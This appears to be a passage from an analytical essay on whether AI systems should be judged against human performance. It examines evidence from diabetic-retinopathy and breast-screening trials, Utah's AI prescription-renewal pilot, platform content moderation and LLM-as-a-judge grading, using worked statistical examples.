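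The measured sensitivity beat the 85% target, but the interval extends more than three points below the target, so the trial did not rule out a true sensitivity under 85%. The non-inferiority tests described earlier are stricter because they require the whole interval to clear the limit. The specificity result would have met that requirement.

A fixed target also depends on what counts as disease. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management*, a review article, describes a later Dutch study in which three retinal specialists graded images under two sets of criteria. The system's sensitivity was 91% under one set and 68% under the other. For sight-threatening disease, it was only about 62% to 64%. This matters for premise 4 because missing these cases harms patients most.

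Under the less favourable criteria, 97% of the patients the system cleared did not have the disease. In document review terms, elusion was only 3%, yet the system missed about a third of the patients who had the disease.

The FDA now asks for more than a single accuracy figure. Makers of devices in the category it created for IDx-DR must test performance under the expected conditions of use, measure how much results vary between operators and devices, and define in advance which software changes could affect safety. In draft guidance on AI devices from January 2025, the FDA also recommends reporting results for patient subgroups and planning for monitoring after release. Medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused.

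### A trial that waited for the missed cancers

In many European breast-screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram. This human baseline is demanding but imperfect. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which screening detected only about 70% of cancers despite double reading. Researchers can calculate such a figure because many of the missed cancers, called interval cancers, are found before the next screening.

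The Swedish MASAI trial used them as its main outcome. The researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to standard double reading or to reading supported by the AI system Transpara, which scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists.

The early results concerned safety and workload. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that in the interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without, with false positives at 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that the rates in the full trial were 6.4 and 5.0 per 1,000, and that radiologists had 44% less reading to do.

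Finding more cancers isn't necessarily better, since some would never have harmed the patient. The panel thought such cancers were unlikely to explain the increase here, because most of the additional cancers were small and invasive. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screening appointments, provide a more direct check, because if AI-supported reading had missed more of the dangerous tumours, more women in that group would have developed symptoms before their next appointment.

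Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published those results in *The Lancet* in 2026. The AI group had 82 interval cancers and the control group had 93, or 1.55 and 1.76 per 1,000 women. The AI group's rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had set a margin of 20% in advance, so the trial narrowly showed non-inferiority but did not show that AI support reduced interval cancers. It did show that sensitivity was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support, at the same specificity.

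The margin is more generous than it looks, because many interval cancers were not there to be found. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists look again at the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Only 37 of the mammograms, or 31%, had visible signs of cancer. If the Swedish proportion was similar, a 20% rise in all interval cancers could mean a rise of nearly two-thirds in the cancers that a reader could have caught:

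0.20 / 0.31 = 0.65

Cancers that no reader could have seen affect both groups equally, so they make the two methods look more alike, as a faulty reference standard can. In MASAI, this is mainly a reason to be cautious about the non-inferiority margin, because the measured difference favoured AI support.

MASAI still supports the no-worse-than-human argument much better than anything in e-discovery does. Premise 1 rests on evidence that mammography screening has reduced deaths from breast cancer. The researchers tested premise 2 against a non-inferiority margin, and random assignment made the groups comparable. The main outcome, the rate of interval cancers, could be measured without assuming that either group's readers were right. It also bears on premise 4, because an interval cancer affects a patient and is not just a disagreement between readers.

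But a radiologist read every mammogram in the trial, so, like Waterloo's 2009 results, it doesn't show how the software would perform alone. MASAI also tested a particular version of the software, 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian study, compared it with version 2.1, which gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, against 87.1% for version 1.7. A clinic that upgraded and kept the same cut-off would send more of these cancers to two radiologists, but it would no longer be using the system the trial tested.

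### Screening studies for systematic reviews

The medical task most like document review is screening for a systematic review, which gathers all the studies on a medical question. Researchers search databases, then sort thousands of titles and abstracts to find the few studies that qualify. Usually two people do the sorting independently. As in discovery, missing something relevant is a more serious mistake than including something irrelevant.

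In a 2025 preprint, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, Cao, Arora and colleagues compared their system, otto-SR, with pairs of human screeners. Sensitivity was 96.7% for the system and 81.7% for the humans, and specificity was about 98% for both. The system's developers ran this comparison, so an independent one would be more convincing.

The otto-SR paper also reran 12 published reviews with the system and recalculated their conclusions using the studies it found. Two reviews gained a statistically significant result and one lost it. This would help with premise 4, because researchers can measure how a missed study affects a review's conclusions by repeating the analysis with the study included. Legal review has no equivalent check, since nobody can rerun a lawsuit to see whether a missed email would have changed the outcome.

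In 2025, Cochrane and three of the other main organisations for evidence synthesis set out a joint position on AI. They accept its use, but hold a review's authors responsible for the decision to use it and expect them to show that it won't undermine the review's rigour. Authors must also report any use of AI that makes or suggests judgments. Unlike the ruling in *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, this position places the burden on the person who chooses the software.

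### Agreement with doctors in Utah

Since December 2025, Utah has let a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. A patient proves their identity, photographs the label of an existing medicine and answers questions about symptoms, side effects and other drugs. The software checks a national database of prescriptions, then either recommends a renewal or sends the request to a physician. It covers about 190 drugs and cannot change a dose or start a new treatment.

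The state waived some of its licensing rules for the pilot. The FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), so the system has not gone through the kind of review that IDx-DR did.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, requires physicians to check every prescription renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal after it goes to the pharmacy, and from then on they check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. (Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* describes the initial requirement as 250 prescriptions in each class of medicine, which would be much stricter.)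 Doctronic must also send the state monthly reports and disclose any complaint or harm it learns of. The document lists agreement with physicians among its benchmarks but sets no pass mark.

When the pilot was announced, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matches physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. That figure comes from 500 urgent-care video visits, not from prescription renewals. The system and the clinician gave the same leading diagnosis in only 81% of those visits.

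Figures for actual renewals came after five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and Doctronic's own physicians agreed with 91% of these recommendations. For the other 9%, the physicians wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. They agreed with 69% of the AI's escalations and called the rest overly cautious.

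The 91% figure is of little use for judging how well the system spots patients who need a closer look. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 requests, assuming physicians judged every escalation.

| | Physician would renew | Physician wanted more caution | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 655 | 65 | 720 |
| AI escalated | 87 | 193 | 280 |
| Total | 742 | 258 | 1,000 |

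The physicians wanted more caution with 258 patients, and the AI escalated 193 of them, a recall of about 75%, even though physicians agreed with 91% of its renewals. A program that renewed everything would have agreed with the physicians 74% of the time while escalating none of those 258 patients.

A second physician reviewed the disputed renewals and usually sided with the AI. Counting a renewal as appropriate if either physician approved it raised the approval rate from 91% to 97%, and on that basis the AI's recall would be about 90%. But this procedure, like the expert's second look in the Redgrave study, was flawed because it could only raise the software's score. Fierce Healthcare does not mention second physicians rechecking renewals that the first had approved. If they had questioned 9% of those too, both physicians would have approved only 83% of the AI's renewals.

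The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state medical board, says reviewers agree with the AI "as often as they agree with each other." This is only the agreement claim, and even that would require two physicians to independently assess the same random set of requests. Getting a second opinion on only the disputed cases can't provide a fair human baseline.

The physicians also judged each renewal from the information the AI had gathered. If the software never asked about a new symptom, or the patient misunderstood the question, the reviewer might have no reason to object. A better test would have a physician interview some of the same patients without seeing the AI's notes. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which would address the reviewers' ties to the company. It would still need new interviews to catch omissions or misunderstandings in the AI's interviews.

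### Safe while doctors are checking

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot, but the state refused. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) argued that the program was already operating at the standard of care because a physician reviewed every decision. Physicians were still approving every renewal in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report.

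That is a good reason to let the first phase continue, but it limits what the phase can show about the AI alone. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page recorded no serious safety incidents, but a dangerous renewal that a physician stopped would not have become an incident. The disagreements themselves are a better source for the state. Doctronic had rated the medical risk of all those reported by then between "no risk" and "minor-to-moderate risk".

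The first phase is also too small to rule out rare harm. If 250 patients went through it without a serious incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2% (the upper 95% confidence limit). With 1,250 patients, the limit would be about 0.24%, or 240 patients in every 100,000. These limits assume that Doctronic hears about every incident, but a patient who ends up in hospital may never tell the company.

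The state also used the parity argument to decide what information the AI should have. Critics wanted Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record. In its *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy objected that this would hold the AI to "a standard not currently met by several conventional channels." Emergency doctors and telehealth services often prescribe without full records, pharmacists can issue emergency refills, and busy clinics may approve renewals after only a brief review.

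Peck made nearly the same argument about technology-assisted review in *Rio Tinto*, and it has the same weakness here. The memo concedes that national data on how carefully clinics review renewals are limited, so nobody knows how safe this part of the human baseline is. It also concedes that an emergency doctor can examine the patient and a local pharmacist may know them, while Doctronic's AI has neither advantage. Missing records matter most in long-term illness, which is the pilot's main use.

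The Office recommended encouraging patients to share their records rather than requiring it, partly because the list of permitted drugs already excluded those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet in the same memo, it proposed laboratory checks for several listed drugs, including the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the removal of flecainide, a heart-rhythm drug. Members of the state's medical and pharmacy boards had raised the risks of these drugs. Their drug-by-drug review was more useful for assessing premise 4 than the agreement rate, which averages over drugs as different as a skin cream and a blood thinner.

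The AI also differs from the doctor it replaces in who is responsible for errors. According to the memo, Doctronic's terms of service denied liability for malpractice and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office proposed removing the denial and lifting the cap for renewals. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR does accept liability by contract. Doctronic has malpractice insurance, but Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace in *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not yet settled who is responsible for such errors.

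Utah has since extended its approach. In October 2026, Nolla Health began using AI to write new prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician will check the first 100 patients' prescriptions beforehand and the next 400 patients' afterwards, then at least 10% each month. The medical board chose the physician overseeing the checks, so the grading is more independent than Doctronic's, and the drugs are less dangerous. But the main check is still a doctor's opinion of the AI's decision. Comparing patients' health with and without the service would provide stronger evidence.

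### What each design secures

| | IDx-DR trial | MASAI trial | Doctronic pilot, first phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human practice is acceptable | Not needed | Supported by evidence on screening | Mostly assumed |
| 2. Machine scores no worse | Replaced by fixed targets | Tested against a 20% margin | Agreement rate with no pass mark |
| 3. Fair measurement | Independent graders with better images | Random assignment and later diagnoses | Company physicians using the AI's notes |
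| 4. Equal consequences | Mostly untested | Partly tested through interval cancers | Risk ratings for disagreements only |

Parties in discovery could adopt some of these methods. The *Broiler Chicken* protocol already resembles the IDx-DR design in its blind grading and preset recall range. Parties could also agree on a non-inferiority margin, as in the MASAI trial.

Follow-up is harder to reproduce in e-discovery because a missed email may never come to light, whereas a woman with an interval cancer will usually see a doctor. Courts could at least record the cases in which responsive documents surface later, along with the review method that missed them. E-discovery seems to have no equivalent of the FDA's injury reports. No agency examines review software before lawyers use it, so each court has to assess a method with whatever evidence the parties bring.

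### When the alternative is no clinician

Requiring an AI system to match a doctor may be too strict when patients would not otherwise see one. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* reports that only half of the patients who should have their eyes checked at least once a year do so, because of cost, distance or a shortage of specialists.

Suppose 1,000 patients have retinopathy and specialists would detect 95% of the cases they see. If half of the patients attend, the specialists find 475 cases. An AI test with 87% sensitivity that reached 80% of patients at their ordinary clinic would find 696. With the 68% sensitivity it had under the stricter grading in the Dutch study, it would still find 544. A less accurate test can therefore have higher end-to-end recall if it reaches enough patients. The patients it flags must still get to a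 specialist for treatment, and some of the gain could be lost if they don't.

The case for prescription renewals is similar. According to estimates in the Utah memo, 22% of the state's adults have no primary care provider, and a patient who can't get an appointment may run out of blood-pressure medicine. The memo also cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States. The estimate doesn't show how many of those deaths easier renewals would prevent. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle attributes only about 30% of nonadherence to difficulty getting a prescription, including its cost.

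The argument also applies only to patients who really have no alternative. Suppose the AI prevents five serious harms for every 1,000 users who would otherwise have run out of medicine, and causes one extra harm for every 1,000 who would otherwise have asked their doctor. If s is the share of users who would have run out, the service does more good than harm when:

5s > 1 − s

So s must be above one in six. These rates are invented, but the calculation shows which facts the state needs. The Office acknowledges that it doesn't know how people who choose the service differ from other patients, and it reported on its status page that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet. Doctronic could ask each user what they would have done without the service, and the state could check some of the answers against pharmacy records. If most users had a doctor who would have renewed the prescription anyway,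 the fair comparison would again be with that doctor.

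## Carrying the standard over to content moderation

A later diagnosis can show that a reader missed a cancer in breast screening, but no later event shows whether a platform was right to remove a post as hate speech, because the answer depends on a rule that the platform wrote and that many users dispute. Platforms also make far more decisions than screening programmes do. In a letter to a committee of British MPs, TikTok (2026) reported removing 175.3 million videos in the last three months of 2025, or about 1.9 million a day. If only 1% of those removals were mistakes, TikTok would have wrongly removed about 19,000 videos a day.

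### How platforms divide and check the work

The moderation practice that new AI would replace is already a mixture of people and older software. Large platforms usually run classifiers over new posts first. The software removes some posts by itself and sends less certain ones to human reviewers, who also handle many of the posts that users report. TikTok's automated systems made 80% of its removals in October 2024, according to a company statement in The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *TikTok plans mass job cuts on UK moderation and safety teams* (2024). SpaceDaily reported that by August 2025 the company was claiming more than 85%.

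A platform can measure accuracy by having trained staff re-judge a random sample of decisions. To measure recall, it must include posts that stayed up, and few of those are violations. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, estimated that an average of 0.29% of tweets were hateful across eight languages. At that rate, finding the 72 or so violations needed to measure 75% recall to within 10 points would take a random sample of about 25,000 posts in each language. At 100 short posts an hour, staff would need 250 hours to read each sample, which a large platform could easily manage.

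Outside auditors can do the same work if they can get the posts. Tonneau and colleagues drew 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Three native speakers labelled each tweet using Twitter's policy, and the researchers checked five months later which tweets were still online.

The third source of evidence is appeals, which cost the platform little extra to count.

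### Why appeals mislead

Suppose a platform removes 10,000 posts, 2,000 of them by mistake. Of the users whose posts were wrongly removed, 10% appeal, compared with 2% of the others. The appeals team grants 80% of the deserved appeals and 10% of the undeserved ones.

| | Removals | Appeals | Reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistaken | 2,000 | 200 | 160 |
| Correct | 8,000 | 160 | 16 |
| Total | 10,000 | 360 | 176 |

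The true error rate is 20%. The platform could correctly report that it reversed 1.8% of its removals, while a critic could correctly report that the platform reversed 49% of the decisions that users appealed. Neither figure is close to 20%. The platform could also halve the 1.8% figure without improving any decisions, by making the appeal form harder to find.

Posts that wrongly stay up are even harder to count this way. Someone who reported a post can complain if the platform leaves it up, but a post that nobody reported produces no complaint. In the 2009 Legal Track, too, an assessor's mistake counted as correct if no team appealed it.

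Reversal rates are especially unreliable for comparing software with people, because platforms tend to send people the harder cases. Suppose software makes mistakes on 2% of easy posts and 20% of hard ones, while people make mistakes on 1% and 10%. People are better at both, but if they review the hard posts and the software reviews the easy ones, their error rate will be five times as high.

DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* recounts that in 2019 a group of independent experts, whose report Facebook had commissioned, asked the company to publish precision and recall for both human and automated decisions. The experts also wanted reversal rates published, but wrote that these "should not stand in as the sole public metric of accuracy". Facebook's response was non-committal.

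### What Meta and TikTok claimed

In March 2026, Meta announced that it would rely less on outside contractors and more on AI to enforce its rules. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reports that the new tools use large language models. Meta wrote in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it will switch to "AI-first enforcement" only when the technology has consistently performed better than its existing systems in all its tests. People will still write the policies and make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts.

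Meta's condition is stricter than a no-worse-than-human standard because the AI has to do better, but it isn't clear what the AI has to beat. Meta says it compares the AI's decisions with those of its "most experienced reviewers", but the AI passes if it does better than "our current methods", which include contractors and older classifiers. If the experienced reviewers only supply the correct answers, the AI could disagree with them often and still pass, as long as the current methods disagreed with them more often.

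Meta reported that its AI caught more than twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, with an error rate more than 60% lower. These figures are relative, so they could describe very different systems. Recall could have doubled from 10% to 20% or from 45% to 90%, and the error rate could have fallen from 50% to 20% or from 5% to 2%. Meta gave no sample sizes, margins of error, or results by language, although it said the new systems cover the languages of 98% of people online.

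Another tool stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details, all of which review teams had missed. This is good evidence that AI can find things people miss, but a fair comparison would also count the scams that people catch and the AI misses.

In 2025 TikTok put more than 400 jobs in its London trust and safety teams at risk while expanding its use of AI. It told the MPs' committee that the evidence suggested the changes would make moderation faster and more effective. According to Nation.Cymru's *TikTok fails to ease MPs' concerns over AI moderation* (2025), the committee noted that TikTok had shared neither its data nor the risk assessment behind this claim. Even a measured improvement could not have shown that AI was the cause, because the claim also covered third-party contractors and specialist teams, and Sky News reported that agency workers in other countries would replace some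 of the London moderators.

TikTok replied that it publishes statistics every quarter. Its April 2026 letter to the committee gave the latest totals, and more detail on the videos it had removed as misinformation.

| | Last quarter of 2024 | Last quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All videos removed | 153.1 million | 175.3 million |
| Misinformation videos removed | 1.3 million | 2.8 million |
| Misinformation removed before anyone reported it | 98.8% | 99.2% |
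| Misinformation removed within 24 hours | 87.8% | 93.7% |
| Misinformation removed before anyone viewed it | 80.1% | 93% |

These percentages describe only the misinformation that TikTok removed. If TikTok found just half of the misinformation on the platform, but found it before any user did, the share removed before a report would still be close to 100%. The last row shows a large gain in speed, which protects viewers if the removals were correct but silences people faster if they were mistakes. The letter gives no error rate for software or people.

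### What the Digital Services Act asks for

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to report on their moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error of the automated means" (Article 15(1)(e), reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*). Article 42 requires the largest platforms to break those indicators down by official EU language.

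Reports were hard to compare at first because each company chose its own format. The European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations* therefore introduced standard templates. Platforms had to start collecting data for them in July 2025, and the first reports using them were due in early 2026.

The templates in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) treat people and software differently. The section on automated means covers indicators of accuracy, while the section on people covers the human resources that a platform devotes to moderation. Human mistakes can appear in a separate section on complaints, which records reversals, but only through appeals, so the problems described above still apply.

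The law also leaves "accuracy" open to interpretation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (Wei, 2023) discusses the need for legal clarification. The definition matters a great deal when violations are rare. Three hypothetical systems can illustrate this on a million posts, of which 2,900 are hateful, the share Tonneau and colleagues found.

| System | Posts removed | Hateful posts removed | Accuracy over all posts | Precision | Recall |
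|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removes nothing | 0 | 0 | 99.7% | – | 0% |
| Cautious | 700 | 580 | 99.8% | 83% | 20% |
| Aggressive | 12,000 | 2,320 | 99.0% | 19% | 80% |

All three systems are at least 99% accurate, including the one that does nothing. A platform that counted only its removals would report precision instead, and the cautious system would look by far the best, even though it leaves four-fifths of the hateful posts online.

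The EU requires more reporting on software than on people, whereas the American judges refused to hold review software to a higher standard. Asking more about software is reasonable, since one faulty classifier can repeat a mistake millions of times before anyone notices. But the Act sets no minimum accuracy, so a platform only has to report how accurate its software is. And if platforms report error rates only for software, outsiders can't check a claim like Meta's that the software does better than people. The experts who advised Facebook had the better idea. A platform that already re-judges a sample of automated decisions could add human decisions to it and have staff judge them all without knowing whether a person or software made each one.

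### Language models against professional reviewers

Zefr, a company that helps advertisers avoid unsuitable videos, compared AI models directly with its professional reviewers. *AI vs. Human Moderators* (Levi, Levi and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on 1,500 videos from TikTok, YouTube, Facebook and Instagram. The models and the reviewers had to identify three kinds of videos: those about drugs, alcohol and tobacco; those about death, injury and war; and those for children.

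| | Recall | Precision | F1 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional reviewers | 97% | 98% | 98% | $974 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 98% | 84% | 91% | $56 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 94% | 87% | $419 |

Gemini's recall was no worse than the reviewers', but its precision was 14 points lower. This gap would matter more on a real platform, where the category would make up a smaller share of videos than the 55% in the test. If that share were 1%, and Gemini and the reviewers each kept their recall and false-alarm rates from the test, the reviewers' precision would fall to roughly 30% and Gemini's to about 4%.

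The design favoured the reviewers. They supplied the original labels, and a senior colleague then checked a sample of their work, apparently knowing what they had decided. A reviewer's decision counted as wrong only if the colleague overruled it. In one case, the colleague overruled a reviewer who had cleared a video about the fictional serial killer Dexter, which all six models correctly flagged. The models also date from 2024 and early 2025, so newer ones may do better.

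Levi and colleagues found that the models did worse on videos in other languages but did not report figures for each language. All six models flagged a Japanese video about caffeine addiction as drug content, an example of the correlated errors that make a second model a poor check on the first.

### Results by language and group

Tonneau and colleagues do give figures by language. The table shows how much their annotators agreed on whether tweets were hateful, offensive or neutral, measured with a version of kappa for three people. It also shows the average precision of the best classifier they tested. Average precision is 1 if the classifier ranks every hateful tweet above all the others, and about 0.003 if it ranks tweets at random.

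| Language | Annotator agreement (kappa) | Best classifier (average precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Turkish | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| German | 0.62 | 0.12 |
| French | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Indonesian | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| Arabic | 0.43 | 0.08 |
| English | 0.42 | 0.11 |
| Portuguese | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Spanish | 0.36 | 0.28 |

Among the best classifiers for each language, the Turkish one scored lowest even though the Turkish annotators agreed most, and the Spanish one scored second highest with the least annotator agreement. This suggests that human disagreement isn't the main obstacle for classifiers, and that a platform can't excuse poor results in a language by pointing out that the rule is disputed. The comparison is rough, because kappa also reflects disagreements about tweets that are offensive but not hateful, and average precision tends to fall where hate is rarer.

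The researchers also tested GPT-5.1, which reached high recall only with very low precision. Their prompt may have made its task harder, because it counted "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group as hate, while their description of the annotators' rule refers to direct attacks and incitement to violence. If the annotators applied a narrower rule, some of the model's false alarms came from following its instructions, which would be a failure of premise 3.

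The audit is more damaging to premise 1. After five months, only 20.4% of the hateful tweets had disappeared, including those that users had deleted themselves. A new system could match that record while leaving about four in five hateful tweets online. The surviving tweets were not mostly borderline. Of the tweets that all three annotators had called hateful, 20.4% had disappeared, compared with 21.3% of those that only one had. These groups are small. The audit also can't show how well moderators judged the tweets they opened, since many tweets may never have reached a moderator. Tonneau and colleagues blame how resources are allocated rather than the limits of detection.

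People sometimes do better than models on the cases that models find difficult. *LLM-C3MOD* (2025) describes a system in which three language models judge posts for hate speech and pass the posts they disagree on to human moderators from other cultures. The models agreed on 143 of 171 posts. On the other 28, the moderators were right 75% of the time, compared with 43% for GPT-4o alone. This comparison overstates the human advantage because the posts were chosen for being hard for models. The larger problem is that the three models were unanimously wrong on 31 posts, and the system sent none of those to a person.

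A good overall score can also hide which users the mistakes affect. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) tests models on reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves without hostility. The models agreed with human annotators considerably less on one slur, the "f-word", than on another, the "b-word". Even models that identified reclaimed uses reasonably well tended to rate them as hateful or toxic. Google's Perspective API was among the weakest tools on this test, although it was the best classifier for all eight languages in the Twitter audit. A platform that chose Perspective for its overall ranking might remove posts by some of the people its hate speech rule was meant to protect.

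Part of this dispute is about the rule itself. If a policy bans a slur whatever the speaker's intention, a model that removes a reclaimed use is applying the policy correctly. Trained staff reviewing the removal would record no error, though the user may feel the platform has made an obvious one. In discovery, a judge can settle what a request means, but on a platform the company usually writes the rule, applies it and evaluates the results.

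### Reviewers under strain

Human moderators often work too fast to be a demanding baseline. Tonneau and colleagues cite an estimate that moderators handle 600 to 800 items a day, or one every 36 to 48 seconds over an eight-hour shift. In an open letter about TikTok's plans, quoted by Sky News, the Trades Union Congress said moderators in countries such as Kenya and the Philippines face "gruelling conditions, poverty pay". A union fighting job cuts has reason to stress this, but TikTok's own plans would move more of the work to outside firms.

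If a platform gives reviewers 40 seconds and little support, it is partly responsible for their mistakes. Judging AI against those reviewers would reward the platform for underfunding them. The Zefr reviewers show that people can do much better on some tasks, at a cost of about 65 cents a video.

Tonneau and colleagues argue better human review is affordable too. They simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and three people independently check each of the top-ranked ones. Preventing 80% of engagement with hateful tweets in English would have cost about 1.3% of Twitter's annual revenue. They assumed the platform would successfully deal with every hateful tweet its reviewers saw, so the real cost could be higher, although using three reviewers per tweet was a cautious choice.

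The platforms' strongest reply is that moderation harms the people who do it. Levi and colleagues cite research on the damage to moderators' wellbeing, and TikTok says it uses AI to reduce how much distressing content they see. This is a good reason to automate even if the software is slightly less accurate. But the benefit goes to moderators, some of whom lose their jobs, while the additional mistakes affect users. As with a drug that has milder side effects, it would be better to measure the loss of accuracy before deciding whether the benefit justifies it.

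The benefit also depends on how a platform uses the software. In the Twitter audit, about half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of the classifiers' rankings, so hate was about 16 times as common there as in a random sample. A moderator who checked 800 random tweets a day would see two or three hateful ones, compared with about 36 if the tweets came from that top 3.2%. If the software removed the top 3.2% without human review, no moderator would have to see them, but about 95% of the removed tweets would not be hateful.

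## Carrying the standard over to the grading of AI outputs

Companies that build language models need to grade far more answers than people can read, and many tasks, such as writing a travel blog post, have no answer key. The companies therefore often use another language model as the grader. To defend this, they usually compare how often the grader agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. Roitblat and colleagues made the same comparison for document review in 2010.

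### What the grader does

The developer gives the grader a question, one or two answers and written instructions. In pairwise comparison, the grader picks the better answer or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer, for example 7 out of 10. The developer can also give the grader a correct solution to consult.

Agreement between people is an appealing standard for AI graders because people disagree about open-ended answers. A grader that matches a person's judgment 70% of the time might be poor if people match each other 95% of the time, but hard to improve on if they match only 65% of the time.

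*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) made this comparison for GPT-4, then a leading model. Six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, then chose between answers shown in pairs. The table shows the results for the first part of each question.

| | Agreement without ties | Agreement with ties |
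|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and people | 85% | 66% |
| People with each other | 81% | 63% |
| Random choices | 50% | 33% |

The figures without ties leave out about a third of the comparisons, but the share is similar for GPT-4 and for people, so the two can be compared reasonably fairly. GPT-4 would probably have passed a non-inferiority test on agreement with a 5-point margin. That supports only the claim about agreement, and any consistent grader has an advantage over people on that measure.

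Agreement also depended on which chatbots were being compared. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and people agreed on nearly 100% of comparisons when one chatbot was much better than the other, but only about 70% when the two were close. A developer who wants to know whether a new model beats its nearest rival should expect agreement closer to 70%.

Some of GPT-4's mistakes were unlike those of a tired person. When the researchers swapped the order of two similar answers, GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict only 65% of the time. It also accepted wrong answers to maths questions in 14 of 20 trials, including for problems it could solve when asked separately. Giving it a reference answer cut these errors to 3 of 20.

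People who disagreed with GPT-4 then saw its reasoning, and they were willing to change their choice in 34% of cases. Like the expert's second look in the Redgrave study, this procedure could only change the results in GPT-4's favor.

A more recent comparison is less favourable to the AI grader. *GDPval*, a paper from OpenAI (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), tested AI models on work tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's, taking over an hour per comparison on average. The researchers also trained a model to imitate these judgments on a set of 220 tasks. It agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, while the professionals agreed with each other 71% of the time.

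Patwardhan and colleagues describe the grader as "only 5% below" human agreement, but they set no margin for judging whether a five-point gap is acceptable. They do not consider the grader a full substitute for professionals, and they still recommend human grading. Their caution seems right, especially since OpenAI trained the grader and sells some of the models it would grade.

### The alternative annotator test

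Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a formal test of whether a model can replace human annotators, the people who label or grade items. They recommend at least three annotators and say that 50 to 100 items are usually enough. The test has five steps:

1. Leave out one annotator.
2. For each item, check whether the model or the absent annotator agrees with more of the remaining annotators. A tie counts in favour of both.
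3. Calculate the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator did at least as well as the model.
4. Test whether the model's share is higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, which allows for the model's lower cost. If so, the model "wins" against that annotator.
5. Repeat for every annotator, correct for having run several tests, and count the wins. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

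Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara each label 100 chatbot answers as good or bad. On one answer, Ann, Ben and the model choose "good" and Cara chooses "bad". With Cara left out, the model matches both Ann and Ben and Cara matches neither, so the model does better. With Ann left out, Ann and the model each match Ben but not Cara, so they tie.

Now suppose all three people agree on 76 answers, and the model disagrees with them on 10 of these. Ann disagrees with the other two on 4 answers, Ben on 8 and Cara on 12. The model agrees with the majority on 3, 6 and 10 of those, respectively. All the other comparisons are ties.

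| Person left out | Model closer | Person closer | Ties | Model's share | Person's share | P, margin 0.15 | P, margin 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 3 | 10 | 87 | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.013 | 0.20 |
| Ben | 6 | 10 | 84 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.004 | 0.07 |
| Cara | 10 | 10 | 80 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.001 | 0.014 |

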